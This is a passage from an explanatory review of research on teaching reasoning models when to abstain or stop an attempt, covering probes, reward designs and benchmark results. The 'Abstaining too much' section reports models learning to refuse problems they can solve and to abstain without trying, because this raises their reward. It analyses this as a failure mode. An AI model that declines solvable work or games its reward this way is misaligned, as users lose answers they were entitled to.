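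The rewritten failures were essential for the 8B model, but the reason is not fully clear. Guan and colleagues say that the reward alone has nothing to reinforce because untrained models never abstain. In their own results, however, the untrained 8B model abstained on 14% of Countdown puzzles and the untrained 14B model on 8%, yet only the 14B model learned from the reward alone. The instructions may have differed between these tests.

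The rewritten examples also teach the model to admit failure at the end of an attempt, not to end the attempt sooner. Each example includes all of the failed reasoning, and the reward doesn't depend on the number of tokens. Responses to the hardest Countdown puzzles were still somewhat shorter, averaging 6,156 tokens compared with 7,042 after training with the reward alone. On the 2024 AIME, the 8B model wrote 16% less than before training, and its accuracy fell by only 0.8 points. But a model could pass all of these honesty tests even if it spent its whole token budget on a hopeless path.

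### Stopping partway through

Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, a different paper with the same main title, put the decision inside the attempt. In their framework, which they call dynamic abstention, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and at any token the system can stop and take a fixed reward r. (The +1/0/−1 scheme is equivalent to r = 0.5, since adding 1 to each score and halving it gives 1, 0.5 and 0.)

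The value of continuing is the continuation success rate, so the model should stop when that rate falls below r, the reward for stopping. The value of r should reflect what happens after the model stops. If the system can pass the problem to a stronger model or a person, r should be higher. If it can restart without a penalty and has a 60% chance of success, r should be 0.6.

Davidov and colleagues prove that, if the value is known exactly, this rule earns at least as much on average as never stopping. But it can stop too soon, because it doesn't account for the option of stopping later. Suppose r is 0.5 and the current chance is 40%, but the next step will show whether the chance is really 80% or zero, with equal probability. Stopping now earns 0.5. Taking one more step, then stopping only if the chance is zero, earns an average of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.65.

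Sampling continuations at every token would take too much compute, so the researchers estimate the value with a probe, a small network that takes the model's internal activations as input. To train it, they collect complete attempts and label every prefix of each attempt 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 if not. Similar prefixes lead to both correct and incorrect answers, so the prediction that best fits these labels is the probability of success. This training updates only the probe, not the language model.

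The researchers tested two models on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. They set the threshold so that the system abstained on 90% of problems and measured accuracy on the rest:

| Model | Accuracy when answering everything | Best other method | Stopping at any token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 75% | 91% |

The probe is clearly informative, but this much caution means the models solve far fewer problems. Out of every 100 problems, Phi-3-mini solved about 6 instead of 16, and the Qwen model about 9 instead of 43. On average the system stopped in the first half of the attempt, even when it abstained on only 10% of problems.

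Neither model writes the very long traces of current reasoning models. In *Nice Fold or Hero Call*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the method on three models that do, counting every abstention as an error. On Omni-Math, another competition set, the method cut Qwen3-4B's tokens from 8,600 to 5,400 per problem, but it also lowered accuracy from 54.5% to 41.4%. Some loss is inevitable under this scoring, because stopping an attempt can't make it correct. Still, the method must have stopped about a quarter of the attempts that would have succeeded, so either the threshold was too high for these problems or the probe was less reliable on long traces.

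### Charging for failed attempts

Zhou and colleagues train the model itself, using a reward that depends on what it can currently do. The title refers to poker, where a player can fold a hopeless hand or make a "hero call", staying in with a hand that looks weak but may win. For each problem, the model makes 16 attempts, any of which can be an abstention, and the attempts are scored as follows:

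| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | +1, plus a bonus of up to 0.3 for a short solution |
| Wrong answer | −0.2 × the share of the token limit used |
| Abstention when none of the 16 attempts succeeds | +0.10 |
| Abstention when at least one succeeds | −0.80 |

A long failure therefore scores worse than a short one, which neither GRPO's usual reward nor the +1/0/−1 reward ensures. The maximum penalty is still much smaller than the reward for success. If abstaining always earned +0.10, an attempt that used a quarter of the limit would need a success chance above 14% to be worthwhile, and one that used the whole limit would need a chance above 25%.

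The reward favours trying even more when the rest of the group also tries, because if one attempt succeeds, those that abstained are penalised. If the 15 other attempts all try and have the same chance of success, even an attempt that uses every token is worthwhile when that chance is above about 2.4%.

Before reasoning, the model must also predict its chance of success and the share of the token limit it will need. Training penalises predictions that differ from the results of the 16 attempts. Training starts with an imitation stage that teaches the format and includes 6,931 examples of abstention, so the model has already abstained before reinforcement learning begins.

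On four mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-4B's average accuracy rose from 73.6% to 74.9% while its token use fell from 10,500 to 4,600 per problem. Two DeepSeek models gained 3.2 and 1.7 points while using about half as many tokens. These figures count abstentions as errors, so the models did not raise their scores by avoiding hard problems.

The token savings came mostly from problems the original model consistently failed. On Omni-Math problems that the original Qwen3-4B failed in all 16 attempts, the trained model abstained in 86% of attempts and used 92% fewer tokens. On problems that the original solved only some of the time, the trained model used 30% fewer tokens and solved a net 48 more. When the researchers set the score for abstaining to zero, the model soon stopped abstaining and used as many tokens as before on the problems the original had always failed.

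This method teaches a model to abstain before it starts reasoning about a problem it can't solve, and the examples of abstention contain almost no reasoning. The penalty on long failures gives the model some incentive to end a bad attempt quickly, but the model isn't directly trained to detect that an attempt has failed after thousands of tokens and then abstain.

### Abstaining too much

A model can lower its futile rate by giving up on every problem. The 8B model that imitated correct answers and abstentions had the lowest futile rate on Sudoku, 5%, but solved no puzzles. Researchers therefore need to report accuracy on solvable problems alongside any measure of abstention.

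Reinforcement learning can produce the same collapse while the average reward rises. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on 30% of problems and a 10% chance on the rest. With the +1/0/−1 reward, answering everything gives an average reward of −0.32, abstaining on everything gives 0, and answering only the easy problems gives +0.24. If the model can't yet tell easy problems from hard ones well, abstaining more often on all of them raises the reward fastest. Once it hardly ever answers, it gets little evidence that some answers would have been correct.

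Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, prove that a model can learn to stop answering when answering everything loses points on average and a shared tendency to answer affects many problems at once. Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, but this penalty also weakens as the model stops answering. In their tests, a 1.5B model stopped answering questions it could still solve within ten training steps. In a single run, a 7B model did the same but began answering again much later.

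Guan and colleagues' Countdown puzzles did not meet one of these conditions, because the models solved about 60% of them and so gained points by answering. The same reward could be much riskier on problems the model usually fails to solve.

The collapse also interferes with the penalty for wrong answers. If a GRPO group of 16 contains 15 abstentions and one answer, that answer gets an advantage of +3.87 if it is correct and −3.87 if it is wrong, whether a wrong answer scores −0.5 or −4.5. Dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty, so the threshold for answering moves to one half, regardless of the threshold the developers intended.

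Zhou and colleagues' training uses the same division, which weakens one of their safeguards. If all 16 attempts abstain, they force one at random to try, to reveal whether the model can now solve the problem. Each abstention then gets an advantage of +0.26 if the forced attempt fails and −0.26 if it succeeds, ignoring the smaller terms in the reward. On average, training therefore keeps favouring abstention until the forced attempt succeeds more than half the time, despite the nominal −0.80 penalty.

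The model did not get stuck this way on a large scale. During reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B's abstention rate fell from 9.3% to 0.7% on Omni-Math problems that the original model could sometimes solve. The other attempts in each group of 16 probably corrected most mistaken abstentions before all 16 abstained. A problem that the model solves 5% of the time is more vulnerable, because all 16 attempts would fail 44% of the time even if none abstained.

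A model might also abstain without trying. Guan and colleagues recognise an abstention by its wording and score it 0 whether it follows 5,000 tokens of work or none, so on any problem with a success chance below one half, abstaining immediately is as good as making a real attempt. However, the failed attempts they rewrite show abstention after real work. Zhou and colleagues penalise an abstention when another attempt at the problem succeeds. With the probe, the model gains nothing by abstaining, because it doesn't make that decision or receive the reward.

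Che and colleagues propose using a confidence threshold, applied after training, to decide which answers to withhold. The model always answers and reports its confidence, and training rewards both correct answers and accurate confidence. Because the model attempts every problem, developers keep getting evidence about all of them, and they can change the threshold without retraining. The method would not by itself save tokens, because the model has to finish an answer before the system can withhold it.

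### When the limits move

Training can teach a model to solve problems it previously couldn't, so a fixed list of problems to abstain on soon goes out of date. Guan and colleagues avoid this by generating new attempts at each step and rewriting only the current model's failures. Once the model solves a puzzle most of the time, the same reward discourages abstaining on it.

Pan and colleagues adjust the credit for abstaining more directly, by adding 1 − 2p to its advantage, where p is the success rate among the attempts in the group that gave an answer. This pushes the model harder to abstain on hard problems and to answer easy ones, but the threshold between the two stays at a success rate of one half. The benefit was small, with their method beating the plain +1/0/−1 reward on 17 of 31 question sets in AbstentionBench.

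*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains agents that search for information. Before this training begins, it estimates the model's chance of answering each question correctly and bases the reward for abstaining on that estimate. During training, it raises the reward if the agent abstains too rarely and lowers it if the agent abstains too often. These adjustments can correct the overall abstention rate, but they may not identify which questions the model has since learned to answer.

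Davidov and colleagues' probe, by contrast, follows each attempt token by token, but it was trained on one version of the model. Further training of the model may change how its internal values relate to its chance of success, so developers would need to collect new attempts and retrain the probe.
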